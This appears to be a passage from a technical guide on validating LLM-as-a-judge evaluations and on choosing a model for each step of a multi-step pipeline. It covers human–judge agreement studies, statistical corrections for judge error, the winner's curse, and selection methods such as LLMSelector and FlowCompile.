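*OSWorld-Pro*, which uses judges to grade each step of a computer-use agent, paired every annotator with an experienced reviewer. The reviewer labeled the whole run alone before the software highlighted where the two differed, so that they could discuss it. Agreement between their labels before discussion ranged from a kappa of 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the question. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, which few builders can afford to pay for twice, so having a second person rate a random third of the sample is a reasonable compromise.

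The benchmark for the judge is how well the two people agree with each other. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and several judge models checked answers to finance and law questions against the same criteria. The kappa between the experts was 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.605, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535.

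This comparison works only if the judge and the second person are checked against the same labels. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two to four people decided whether each run of a phone agent had succeeded. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs, while the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9%. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, because the annotators settled their disagreements before the labels were final. That removed some individual mistakes from the labels, whereas the 88.4% reflects the mistakes of both people in each pair. If two people make independent mistakes and agree 88.4% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time.

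### How well judges have agreed with people

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone and graded the same runs in two ways. One judge read the whole run at once, while the other read each step separately and a program combined its verdicts. The table compares these results with those of the other studies.

| Source | What the judge graded | Sample | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
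|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld-Pro*, September 2026 | Single steps, four questions each | 305 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Macro F1 of 82.0 | 95.4 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Whether the agent completed each subgoal | 2,814 subgoals | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Jang and colleagues, June 2026 | Whole runs, read at once | 128 runs | GPT-5.4 Mini | Kappa of 0.77 | Not reported |
| Jang and colleagues | Whole runs, read step by step | The same 128 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Kappa of 0.61 | Not reported |
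| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | Whole runs | 931 runs | Five models, six methods | 76.4% to 90.9% | 88.4% |
| *SkillForgeBench*, October 2026 | Yes/no criteria about a run | 941 decisions, 50 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Kappa of 0.90 | Not reported |
| Akyürek and colleagues, November 2025 | Yes/no criteria about one written answer | 101 tasks | Three models | Kappa of 0.54 to 0.61 | Kappa of 0.59 |

Only the first row measures agreement on single steps. The metrics also differ, so a macro F1 of 82 isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.77.

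### Why the figures differ so much

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. Jang and colleagues' whole-run judge made no mistakes on 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but was wrong on about 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched people at identifying which subgoal a step served (97.0 against 98.4). It did much worse at deciding whether the subgoal was feasible at that point (61.9 against 91.6) and whether the step made progress (74.7 against 94.1). It answered "not feasible" less often than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. At its highest reasoning setting, it gave that answer 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people.

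The number of wrongly accepted criteria also depends on how a program combines verdicts. At each step, Jang and colleagues' step-by-step judge saw one screenshot and the agent's action and reasoning. A criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it at any step, so a single mistake was enough. A judge with a 1% chance of wrongly accepting an unmet criterion at each step has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 40 independent steps. The step-by-step judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge. That is a good reason to avoid this rule, but it isn't evidence against scoring steps individually.

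Raters agree more easily when the criteria are clear. For *SkillForgeBench*, two experts split and rewrote the criteria until each one had an explicit condition for passing. The questions in *PRBench* leave more to professional judgment, and its experts disagreed more.

Some labels presented as human ratings come partly from models. In the field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people scored only 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those scores labeled the other 39. Agreement with such labels is partly agreement between models. Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. In a separate audit of *SkillForgeBench*'s tasks and rubrics, two experts agreed on 95.9% of ratings, where agreement meant any two ratings within one point on a five-point scale. Under that definition, two people who gave fours and fives at random would agree 100% of the time.

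The same judge can also do worse on a different agent. Jang and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, though these two samples are small. Agreement also varied with the judge. On the original runs, Gemini 3 Flash as the judge reached 0.79, but the full-size GPT-5.4 reached only 0.51 because it failed 27 runs that people had passed. A builder therefore can't assume that a published agreement figure will hold for their own agent, even with the same judge model.

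### Correcting a defect rate

Once the builder knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, they can estimate the true defect rate in a new batch from the share of outputs that the judge flags. As in the comparison of two extractors, that share depends on the true defect rate, *d*:

flag rate = recall × *d* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *d*)

Collecting the terms with *d* gives

flag rate − false-alarm rate = (recall − false-alarm rate) × *d*

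and therefore

*d* = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to LLM judges.

Suppose last month's random audit covered 200 figures. The judge flagged 20 of the 50 defective ones and 3 of the 150 sound ones, so its recall was 40% and its false-alarm rate was 2%. This month it flags 12% of 2,000 new figures. The estimated defect rate is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or about 26%, which is more than twice the flag rate.

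That estimate is much less certain than you would expect from a sample of 2,000. With 20 of 50 defects caught, the 95% interval for recall runs from 28% to 54%, so the defect rate could be anywhere from 19% to 39%. With 3 false alarms out of 150, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, which by itself would move the estimate between 18% and 29%.

Lee and colleagues' interval takes all of this into account. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

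[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *d*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *d*)² × *A*(1 − *A*)/*m*₂ ] / (*R* − *A*)²

where *F* is the flag rate among *n* new outputs, *R* is the recall measured on *m*₁ defective outputs, and *A* is the false-alarm rate measured on *m*₂ sound ones. In the example, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, and the full method gives an interval from 15% to 37%. Grading more new figures would barely narrow it, because the first term is already the smallest.

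#### How many ratings it takes

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human ratings narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points, but this is an unusually easy case. The judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the corrected estimate is that no answers are right, and the interval can only extend upward from zero. If the same judge passed half of the answers, 200 ratings would give an interval about 21 points wide.

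They also propose a way to choose how many defective and sound outputs to rate. The builder first rates about ten of each, then calculates the numbers that would make the interval shortest. For the extractor, about 55% of the rated figures should be defective, although only a quarter of its output is. The extra defects have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the judge, such as customer complaints, because using the judge's own flags would make the measured recall too high.

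Lee and colleagues provide code for calculating the interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, which is meant for small samples.

#### When the correction breaks down

If recall equals the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by zero. The judge then flags the same share of outputs whatever the defect rate is, so its flags contain no information about that rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly states that the two rates must differ for the formula to be used. The correction is also unreliable when the two rates are close. With a recall of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, one extra percentage point of flags raises the estimated defect rate by 33 points.

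A flag rate of zero is also a problem, because with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula gives a defect rate of about −5%. Chance can produce this in a small batch, but in a large one it means the judge no longer behaves as it did in the audit. The result is worse for the ordering agent's release gate, which flagged none of 100 rounds. Its recall and false-alarm rate in that batch were both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

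The correction can also make a comparison worse. Suppose two extractors both have a defect rate of 26%, but the judge catches 40% of the first one's defects and only 20% of the second one's, which look more plausible. It flags 12% of the first extractor's outputs and about 7% of the second's. If the builder measures recall only on the first extractor and uses it for both, the corrected rates are 26% and 12%, so the correction widens a false gap of 5 points to 14. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this problem can become severe when recall is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate. Auditing each candidate separately fixes it.

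A judge's recall can also vary within one candidate's outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in a constrained estimate, and one version lets them differ between groups of outputs. For the extractor, the groups could be figures from the income statement and figures from the notes. Each group still needs enough human ratings of its own.

### Correcting an average score

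For scores on a scale, the builder can correct the average with prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average over everything and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all steps + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the audited steps

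Suppose the judge scores 2,000 steps and gives them an average of 7.4. People rate 100 of these steps, picked at random from different runs, and score them 0.9 lower than the judge on average. The corrected mean is 6.5.

The standard error has two parts, one from the correction and one from the judge's average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, the correction has a standard error of 1.4/√100, or 0.14. If the judge's own scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average over 2,000 steps has a standard error of 0.03, and the combined standard error is still about 0.14. The human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 1.8, would give a standard error of 0.18. Matching the combined standard error without the judge would take about 156 human ratings instead of 100.

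The judge helps only because its scores rise and fall with the human ones. If the differences had a standard deviation above 1.8, adding the judge would make the estimate less certain than the 100 ratings alone. The builder can avoid this by giving the judge a weight *w*:

corrected mean = human mean on the audited steps + *w* × (judge's mean on all steps − judge's mean on the audited steps)

When *w* is 1, this formula is the same as the first one, and when *w* is 0, the judge's scores have no effect. The best weight in the example is about 0.75, though using it hardly changes the error.

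The 0.9 is an average over all kinds of step. The judge may overrate the extractor by only 0.2 points but the planner by 1.6. Subtracting 0.9 from both would then make the extractor look worse than it is and the planner look better. If 100 ratings are split evenly among four subtasks, each gets 25, and the standard error of each subtask's correction is 0.28. Comparing subtasks therefore requires several times as many ratings as estimating the overall average.

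#### Which correction to use on a new batch

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same on the audited steps as on the batch being scored. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human ratings and the judge's scores is the same on both. That assumption is safe when the audited steps are a random sample of the batch, but not when they come from an earlier batch.

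Suppose a better prompt reduces the extractor's defect rate from 26% to 10%. With a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the judge now flags 5.8% of figures. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.058 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 10%, which is the true rate. In the old audit, the defect rate people found was 14 percentage points higher than the rate the judge flagged. Adding that gap to 5.8% gives about 20%, twice the true rate.

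Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, although they acknowledge it can be less precise than the alternatives. The correction can still be wrong after a prompt change. If the new prompt fixes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the judge's recall may fall to 25%. It would then flag 4.3% of figures, and the corrected estimate would be 6% instead of 10%. If the builder can audit the new batch, a fresh random sample is safer than either correction based on an old one.

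#### Correcting for length

Some corrections target a known bias instead of the overall gap, for example by subtracting points for long outputs. Human ratings should be collected before applying these too, since length is sometimes relevant. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction for picking the best few of several candidates. People also gave longer summaries higher scores in one dataset, so removing the effect of length made the judge's choices worse. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length is unrelated to which answer is right. For the accounts pipeline, a builder could check whether the accountant also prefers longer search plans before penalizing the planner for them.

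### How many ratings a judge can save

In the example of 2,000 steps, the judge made 100 human ratings worth about 156. A better judge would do more, but there is a limit. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, and the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs, the best weighting makes *m* ratings worth

*m* / (1 − ρ²)

Halving the number of ratings therefore takes a correlation of 0.71, and reducing it to a fifth takes 0.89.

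Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

Suppose an extractor gets 10% of its figures wrong and the judge also misjudges 10% of the figures. The judge is most useful if it catches every defect and all its errors are false alarms. Its verdicts then have a squared correlation with the truth of 0.44, so combining them with 100 human ratings gives the precision of 180 human ratings alone, which is still less than double. A judge that misses some of the defects reduces the number of ratings needed by less. When Dorner and colleagues tested correction methods on real evaluations, the reduction was smaller than the theoretical limit.

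A strong judge given the whole filing may well be more accurate than the cheap extractor it checks, in which case the limit doesn't apply. The limit is more likely to apply when the builder is testing a new model that is better than the judge. It also concerns only estimates of average quality, so a judge that saves few ratings may still be worth running to find faulty steps for a person to fix.

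### Using the labels to calibrate a panel

A builder with several judges can use the human labels to work out how much to trust each combination of votes. Li's method for this, which the paper tests on comparisons between pairs of answers, has three main stages:

1. It combines the votes into one probability that the first answer is better, giving each judge a weight based on how often it was right on the labeled pairs. A judge with few labels gets a weight near zero.
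2. It fits a curve that corrects the probability for any overall lean in the panel. If the panel is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, the curve lowers the 90%.
3. It fits a second, more flexible curve that can correct confident "yes" and confident "no" predictions differently.

Li measures the result with log loss, which penalizes assigning a low probability to the correct answer and is zero for perfect predictions. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, the full panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. Li recommends at least 30 labels and suggests removing judges whose replies a program often can't read.

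The curves mattered more than how the votes were combined. On JudgeBench, another of the test sets, a simple majority vote had a log loss of 0.568 before the final curve and 0.023 after it. But these results look too good to use for planning a label budget. Before the curve, Li's weighted panel picked the right answer on 73.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. Its log loss of 0.016 afterwards is possible only if it favored the right answer on at least 97% of them, and rescaling a single probability shouldn't help that much. The data may have nearly always recorded the better answer in the same way, so that the curve was fitted to that pattern instead of the judges' reliability.

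A builder who tries the method should randomize which output comes first and check the result on labeled pairs that weren't used to fit the curves. The method also needs a separate test on single steps, because a single probability can summarize a comparison between two answers more easily than the extractor's several kinds of fault.

### When a calibration expires

A calibration is specific to one judge grading one model's outputs on one mix of tasks. If any of these changes, the correction may be wrong, but the builder doesn't always need new human ratings.

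| What has changed | What the builder should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt, view or software | Run the new judge on the outputs that people have already rated, and recalculate its error rates |
| The model or prompt that performs the step | Have people rate a random sample of the new outputs |
| The mix of tasks | Reweight the old ratings by kind of task, and rate any kind that is new |
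| The rubric | Have people rate the old sample again on the criteria that changed |

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with because the human ratings are still valid, but it can change the scores a lot. In *SkillForgeBench*, GPT-5.5 judged that Claude Opus 4.8 met every completion criterion on 52% of 50 tasks, close to the human raters' 54%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same work, the figure was 30%. Both judges ranked the three agents they graded in the same order, so switching judges would not have affected the ranking. But a correction based on GPT-5.5's mistakes would have been badly wrong for Sonnet's scores. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so the builder should rescore the human-rated outputs on a schedule as well as after switching judges.

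Changing the model that runs the step requires more work, since nobody has rated the new model's outputs. Jang and colleagues' kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.49 on another agent's runs, which shows how much agreement may change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine whether fine-tuned judges still work on answers from newer models, on answers from older ones and on new questions. A builder needs to ask the same about a prompted judge.

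A small set of human ratings can detect only large changes in the judge's recall. If recall falls from 40% to 20%, the builder needs about 50 defects from before the change and 50 from after it for the difference to exceed two standard errors. That means rating about 190 randomly chosen figures each time if 26% are defective, or 1,000 if 5% are. At the lower rate, the builder would do better to use planted defects for routine checks and have the accountant rate figures only when there is a new model or prompt.

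## Choosing a model or prompt for each step by its scores

A builder with a tested judge can use its scores to choose a model or prompt for each step. Suppose each of the accounts pipeline's four steps has five candidate models. That makes 5⁴, or 625, possible pipelines, and trying each on 100 questions would take 62,500 full runs. Scoring the steps separately involves only 20 pairings of a step with a model. The builder then uses the highest-scoring model for each step.

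### When a better step makes a worse pipeline

This shortcut assumes that a better step makes a better pipeline. The assumption fails if a later step depends on something the judge doesn't score.

Suppose the current extractor writes Harrow Foods' interest expense for 2025 as 20. A new extractor makes fewer mistakes, but it copies figures exactly as the accounts show them, with expenses in brackets, so it writes (20). The judge compares this with the filing and passes it. The calculator's code treats brackets as a minus sign, so it now calculates interest cover as −4.0 for 2024 and −4.5 for 2025, and the writer reports that it got worse. The new extractor has the higher score, but every answer about interest cover is now wrong.

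Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested all 81 ways of assigning nine models to two roles on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A planner received the question and could pass work to a solver, which had search tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model by itself, but all nine pipelines that used it as the planner scored about 32% and finished in the bottom eleven. As planner, Opus often answered from memory and never called the solver. With the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, accuracy was 74.27%.

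In the same study's math pipeline, where one model answered and another criticized the answer, the choice of model for one role mattered much less to the other. When Opus wrote the answers, results with all nine critics were within 2.9 points of each other. *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the assumptions behind step-by-step selection rarely hold in practice. These two pipelines suggest that whether they hold depends on the step. Selecting by a step's own score is riskier for a planner that decides whether later steps run at all than for a calculator that returns one number.

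Some systems measure part of the interaction between steps. *Atlas* (2026) profiles how the choice of model at one stage affects the quality of the next stage's output. In the accounts pipeline, testing every pair of models on neighboring steps would require 75 pairings instead of 625 full pipelines, and it would reveal the problem with the brackets. *Compass* (2026) describes Optimas, which gives each component a reward function and keeps that function aligned with the whole system's performance.

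### LLMSelector: improving one module at a time

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, introduced LLMSelector, which uses a language model to estimate how well each step, or module, performs. It needs a set of training questions with known answers and works as follows:

1. It starts with a random choice of model for every module.
2. It takes one module and, for each training question, tries every candidate model there while leaving the other modules unchanged.
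3. A language model called the diagnoser reads the question, every module's output, the final output and the correct answer. If the final output is right, it reports no error. Otherwise, it decides whether this module contributed to the mistake.
4. For each question, LLMSelector keeps the model with the best module score. This score can also include a bonus for a correct final answer.
5. It takes the assignment that is most common across the questions and moves to the next module. It stops when the assignment no longer changes or the budget runs out.

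Chen and colleagues prove that this finds the best assignment for the training questions under certain conditions. Each question must have a single best assignment, and a better module must never make the final result worse. The ranking of models for one module must not depend on which models the other modules use, and improving one module must not harm another. The extractor with the brackets breaks the last condition because it harms the calculator. They acknowledge that the conditions don't always hold, but found that the method still worked well.

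The experiments tested ten models from 2024 on six tasks, using half of each dataset for selection and the other half for evaluation. DSPy, the comparison method in the table, optimized the prompts but used GPT-4o throughout.

| Task | Best single model in every module | DSPy | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 89% | 87% | 95% |
| Writing a paragraph with required concepts | 75% | 71% | 84% |
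| Short factual questions | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Checking claims | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Finding a sum in a table and solving it | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a riddle in a table and solving it | 44% | 0% | 100% |

The two largest gains come from artificial tasks that suit the method unusually well. In the sums task, one module finds an entry in a long table and the other solves it, which requires knowing whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved it correctly, but no model was good at both.

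This task shows why step scores can guide a search better than final answers. With GPT-4o mini in both modules, changing either one alone didn't improve the final accuracy, so a search that used only final answers got stuck. The diagnoser marked Claude's correct entry as right even though the other module then got the sum wrong. LLMSelector reached the best assignment after trying 10 of the 25 possibilities.

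On the factual questions, three models each proposed an answer and three others debated the proposals. LLMSelector chose GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the proposers. All three proposers have the same job, so one model would be best for all of them if only the quality of each step mattered. On one question the three chosen models gave different answers and the debaters picked the right one, while GPT-4o in all three places kept giving the same wrong answer. LLMSelector's module scores depend on the final answer, so they can measure the value of this variety, which a judge would miss if it scored each proposal by itself.

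That dependence also means LLMSelector can't run without known answers. The diagnoser reports no error whenever the final output is right, even if the extractor recorded all of Harrow's figures in the wrong units.

### FlowCompile: scoring steps against a stronger model's work

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCompile*, score each step before they put any pipeline together. For each step, their system chooses a model and a limit on how many tokens it can spend on reasoning, and it can also drop optional steps. It has four stages:

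1. A strong reference model, GPT-5, performs every step of the workflow on questions with known answers. The system records the input and output of each call.
2. A judge reads the whole trace and the correct answer, and keeps the calls that were well executed and helped produce a good final answer. Their outputs become stand-in targets, which play the role of gold labels for the steps.
3. Each candidate receives the same inputs as the reference model. A program checks its outputs where it can, by matching answers or running code. Otherwise, a judge decides whether the output is equivalent to the stand-in target or just as useful to later steps.
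4. Simple formulas combine the steps' accuracies and running times into an estimate for each possible pipeline. The system keeps the pipelines for which no other is estimated to be both faster and more accurate.

For steps in sequence, the formula multiplies their accuracies. If the accounts pipeline's steps were right 95%, 90%, 98% and 97% of the time, the estimate would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 81%. Increasing the extractor's accuracy from 90% to 94% would raise the estimate to 85%. The formula would give the same estimate for the extractor that writes brackets, because it has no term for how well two steps work together.

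For parallel attempts at the same problem, the formula gives the chance that at least one is right. If three attempts are each right 80% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. This estimate is too high if the attempts come from the same model and tend to fail on the same questions, as the judges on a panel do.

Scoring individual steps takes far less computation than running every configuration of a workflow. The HotpotQA workflow had about 1.04 million possible configurations, and running them all would have taken about 173,000 hours. FlowCompile instead scored 240 settings of individual steps, which took about an hour on 32 high-end processors.

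Li and colleagues then ran 20 of the selected pipelines on each of four benchmarks. The estimates correctly predicted which pipeline was more accurate for an average of 90% of pairs. The lowest figure was 81%, on a set of math problems called MATH-500. The next table compares the most accurate type of pipeline that FlowCompile selected with simpler choices. The candidates were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

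| Benchmark | 14B model in every step | 4B model in every step | FlowCompile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 95.6%, 168 s | 95.6%, 94 s | 96.0%, 88 s |
| MATH-500 (math) | 96.5%, 356 s | 93.8%, 187 s | 95.3%, 186 s |
| HotpotQA | 86.3, 26.5 s | 83.9, 12.5 s | 86.7, 7.8 s |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.0%, 329 s | 78.7%, 186 s | 79.0%, 52 s |

The HotpotQA scores use F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers. FlowCompile was on average 3.4 times as fast as the 14B model and about as accurate. But on GSM8K, using the 4B model for every step did nearly as well. Choosing a model for each step wasn't the main source of the gains on HotpotQA either. On a measure that combines accuracy and speed, FlowCompile scored 69.7 when it could choose only the models, 83.2 when it could also limit their reasoning, and 88.4 when it could also drop steps.

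### What a stand-in target inherits

FlowCompile uses known answers to filter the reference model's calls, shows them to the judge that compares outputs, and checks some steps against them directly. In the four benchmarks, nearly every step produces or revises an attempt at the final answer, so the scores depend heavily on the known answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about steps such as planning and retrieval, whose scores would depend more on the stand-in targets.

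A stand-in target can contain the reference model's mistakes. If the reference extractor gets Harrow's units wrong, the final ratio is still right, so the judge may keep the call as a target. A candidate that reads the units correctly may then lose points for disagreeing with it.

The targets can also reflect the reference model's habits. If that model always searches for the note on finance costs, a judge may mark down an equally good plan that starts with the income statement. The instruction to accept equally useful outputs reduces this problem only if the judge applies it correctly. A candidate from the reference model's family may also get a higher score just because it works similarly.

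The filter also removes many of the cases that the reference model found too hard, because it keeps only calls that led to a good answer. The candidates get unusually clean inputs, since a strong model performed all the earlier steps. A cheap calculator may do well on GPT-5's extractions and much worse on those of the cheap extractor it will work with.

Li and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with GPT-5-mini and the tiny Qwen3-1.7B as reference models, and the selected pipelines performed about as well. This is reassuring for this workflow, but its steps mostly write, combine or format answers, so the result may not hold for a planner. For a planner, a builder could collect targets from two reference models of different families and have a person read the cases where a candidate matches only one target.

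### Picking the luckiest candidate

Choosing the highest score also favors candidates that scored well by chance. Suppose ten planners are equally good, with a true average of 7.0, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.3 points. The highest of the ten measured averages will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors (0.46 points) above the true value, so the winner will typically score about 7.5.

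| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the winner's score | With a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.17 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. If all ten planners get the same questions, only the part of the error that differs between planners counts. The usual threshold of two standard errors is also too low when comparing ten planners. A single planner scores more than two standard errors above its true average about 2% of the time, but at least one of ten does about 21% of the time.

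Using the same data to pick the best-scoring model or prompt and to report its score tends to make the reported score too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it affects the choice of prompts even though nobody trains the model.

Picking any one of ten equal planners does harm only if the winner costs more than the current planner or the builder counts the 0.46 points as progress. If the builder also chooses among ten candidates for each of the other three steps, those steps will show false gains too.

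Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top entry's score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. The method also groups entries whose order is uncertain, and it put 13 of the 173 entries in the top group. A builder who finds several planners in the top group can choose the cheapest.

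Small test sets make the problem much worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored higher. With 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on unused items, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The tasks had known answers, so judge error didn't contribute to this gap. Some of the inflation came from reusing the same items in every round, which is a problem for anyone who keeps optimizing against the same judge.

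The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it again on fresh ones. If the ten planners are equally good, the winner's second score will average 7.0. The builder should also run the current planner on the fresh questions. Rerunning the judge on the old questions isn't enough, because those questions may have happened to suit the winner.

Scoring the chosen model or prompt again on unused questions removes the bias from selection, but not random error or the judge's own bias. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to make the measured gain right on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

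### When judge scores misstate the gap

Candidates can get similar average scores from a judge even when they differ greatly. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 workplace tasks involving several languages. Programs graded the finished files for properties such as correct values and complete columns, and an LLM judge rated the files' quality. The test covered whole deliverables, so it is only indirect evidence about steps.

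For the 18 combinations of model and agent software with enough judge scores, the judge's average scores fell between 0.73 and 0.84, while the programs' grades ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. GLM-5.2 running in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 running in OpenClaw both got 0.831 from the judge, but their grades were 0.887 and 0.709. Across all tasks and agents, the correlation between judge score and grade was 0.23. Among outputs with a grade of at least 0.5, it was about 0.02.

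The narrow range is partly due to how the paper calculates the averages. It must leave out tasks that the judge scored zero, because some of the averages would be impossible with the zeros included. For example, one agent averages 0.806 with only 50 nonzero scores, but even 50 perfect scores would average 0.75 over all 67 tasks. Counting the zeros would widen the range to about 0.60–0.82. The judge's averages would still be a poor guide to the grades, since Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw would have the fourth-highest judge average and the third-lowest grade.

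The judge may have detected faults in the writing that the programs couldn't check, so some of the disagreement may not be error. Self-preference could also explain it. The paper names GPT-5.4 as the judge in one place and Opus 4.7 in another, and Opus 4.7 would have been scoring its own work. In either case, a builder who needs correct values and complete columns would have chosen badly by using the judge's scores.

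A judge can also exaggerate the gap between two models on one kind of question and understate it on another. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) studied routing, which means sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. Four Gemma models each answered the same 51,689 questions. According to the judge, 17% of the questions were not fully answered by any of the models, which would limit what any router could achieve.

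Garg and Sagtani checked the judge on two multiple-choice tests by comparing the chosen letters with the answer key. The table shows how much more accurate the largest model was than the smallest.

| Test | Gain according to the judge | Gain according to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

Suppose a builder would pay for the large model only if it gained at least 20 points. For general knowledge, the builder would reject it based on the judge's scores but accept it based on the answer key. The judge often marked down MMLU answers that had the right letter. On MedQA, it gave full marks to some answers from the larger models that were confident and well written but had the wrong letter. The judge used the same model as one of the four candidates, which may have added to the bias.

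The test conditions also distorted the scores. A limit on output length cut off 65% of MMLU answers and 57% of MedQA answers, so models could lose points on answers they hadn't finished. On MMLU, the program couldn't find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's replies and 5.4% of the largest model's. The tests used single questions rather than pipeline steps, but the same faults can affect any step. A builder should check for cut-off outputs and unreadable formats before concluding that a candidate is weak.

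Correcting the scores doesn't always reduce the estimated share of questions that no model answers correctly, which routing can't fix. On MedQA, the judge rated none of the four models' answers fully correct for 3% of questions, while the largest model alone chose the wrong letter on about 17%. The share that all four got wrong is below that 17%, but the judge's 3% may be too low.

### When to switch and when to run the whole pipeline

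A builder can switch models on step scores alone if the new model's output has the same form as the old one's, later steps use it in the same way, and human ratings of both models' outputs show that the judge treats them alike. The size of the gap then decides the matter:

1. Before scoring anything, set the smallest gain that would be worth the cost of switching, such as 0.2 points.
2. Choose the best candidate on one set of questions. Then score it and the current model on a fresh set.
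3. Switch if the candidate's lead on the fresh set, minus two standard errors, is larger than the smallest worthwhile gain.

With 225 fresh questions and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the differences between the two models' scores, the standard error is 0.1. A lead of 0.5 is enough to switch because subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.3, but a lead of 0.3 leaves only 0.1, which isn't enough. For a cheaper model, the builder instead sets the largest acceptable loss in score and switches if the measured loss plus two standard errors is below it.

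The builder should run the whole pipeline if the new model changes the format of the output, if the step decides which later steps run, or if several steps change at once. About 20 questions are enough to reveal a fault like the brackets, which affects nearly every run. Smaller effects require more questions, and the old and new pipelines should answer the same ones. Suppose both pipelines answer 100 questions, and on 15 of them only one pipeline is right. If the new pipeline is the right one on 12 of those 15, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if the pipelines were equally good. When the correct answers aren't known, a person can compare the two pipelines' answers blind, reading only the questions on which they differ.

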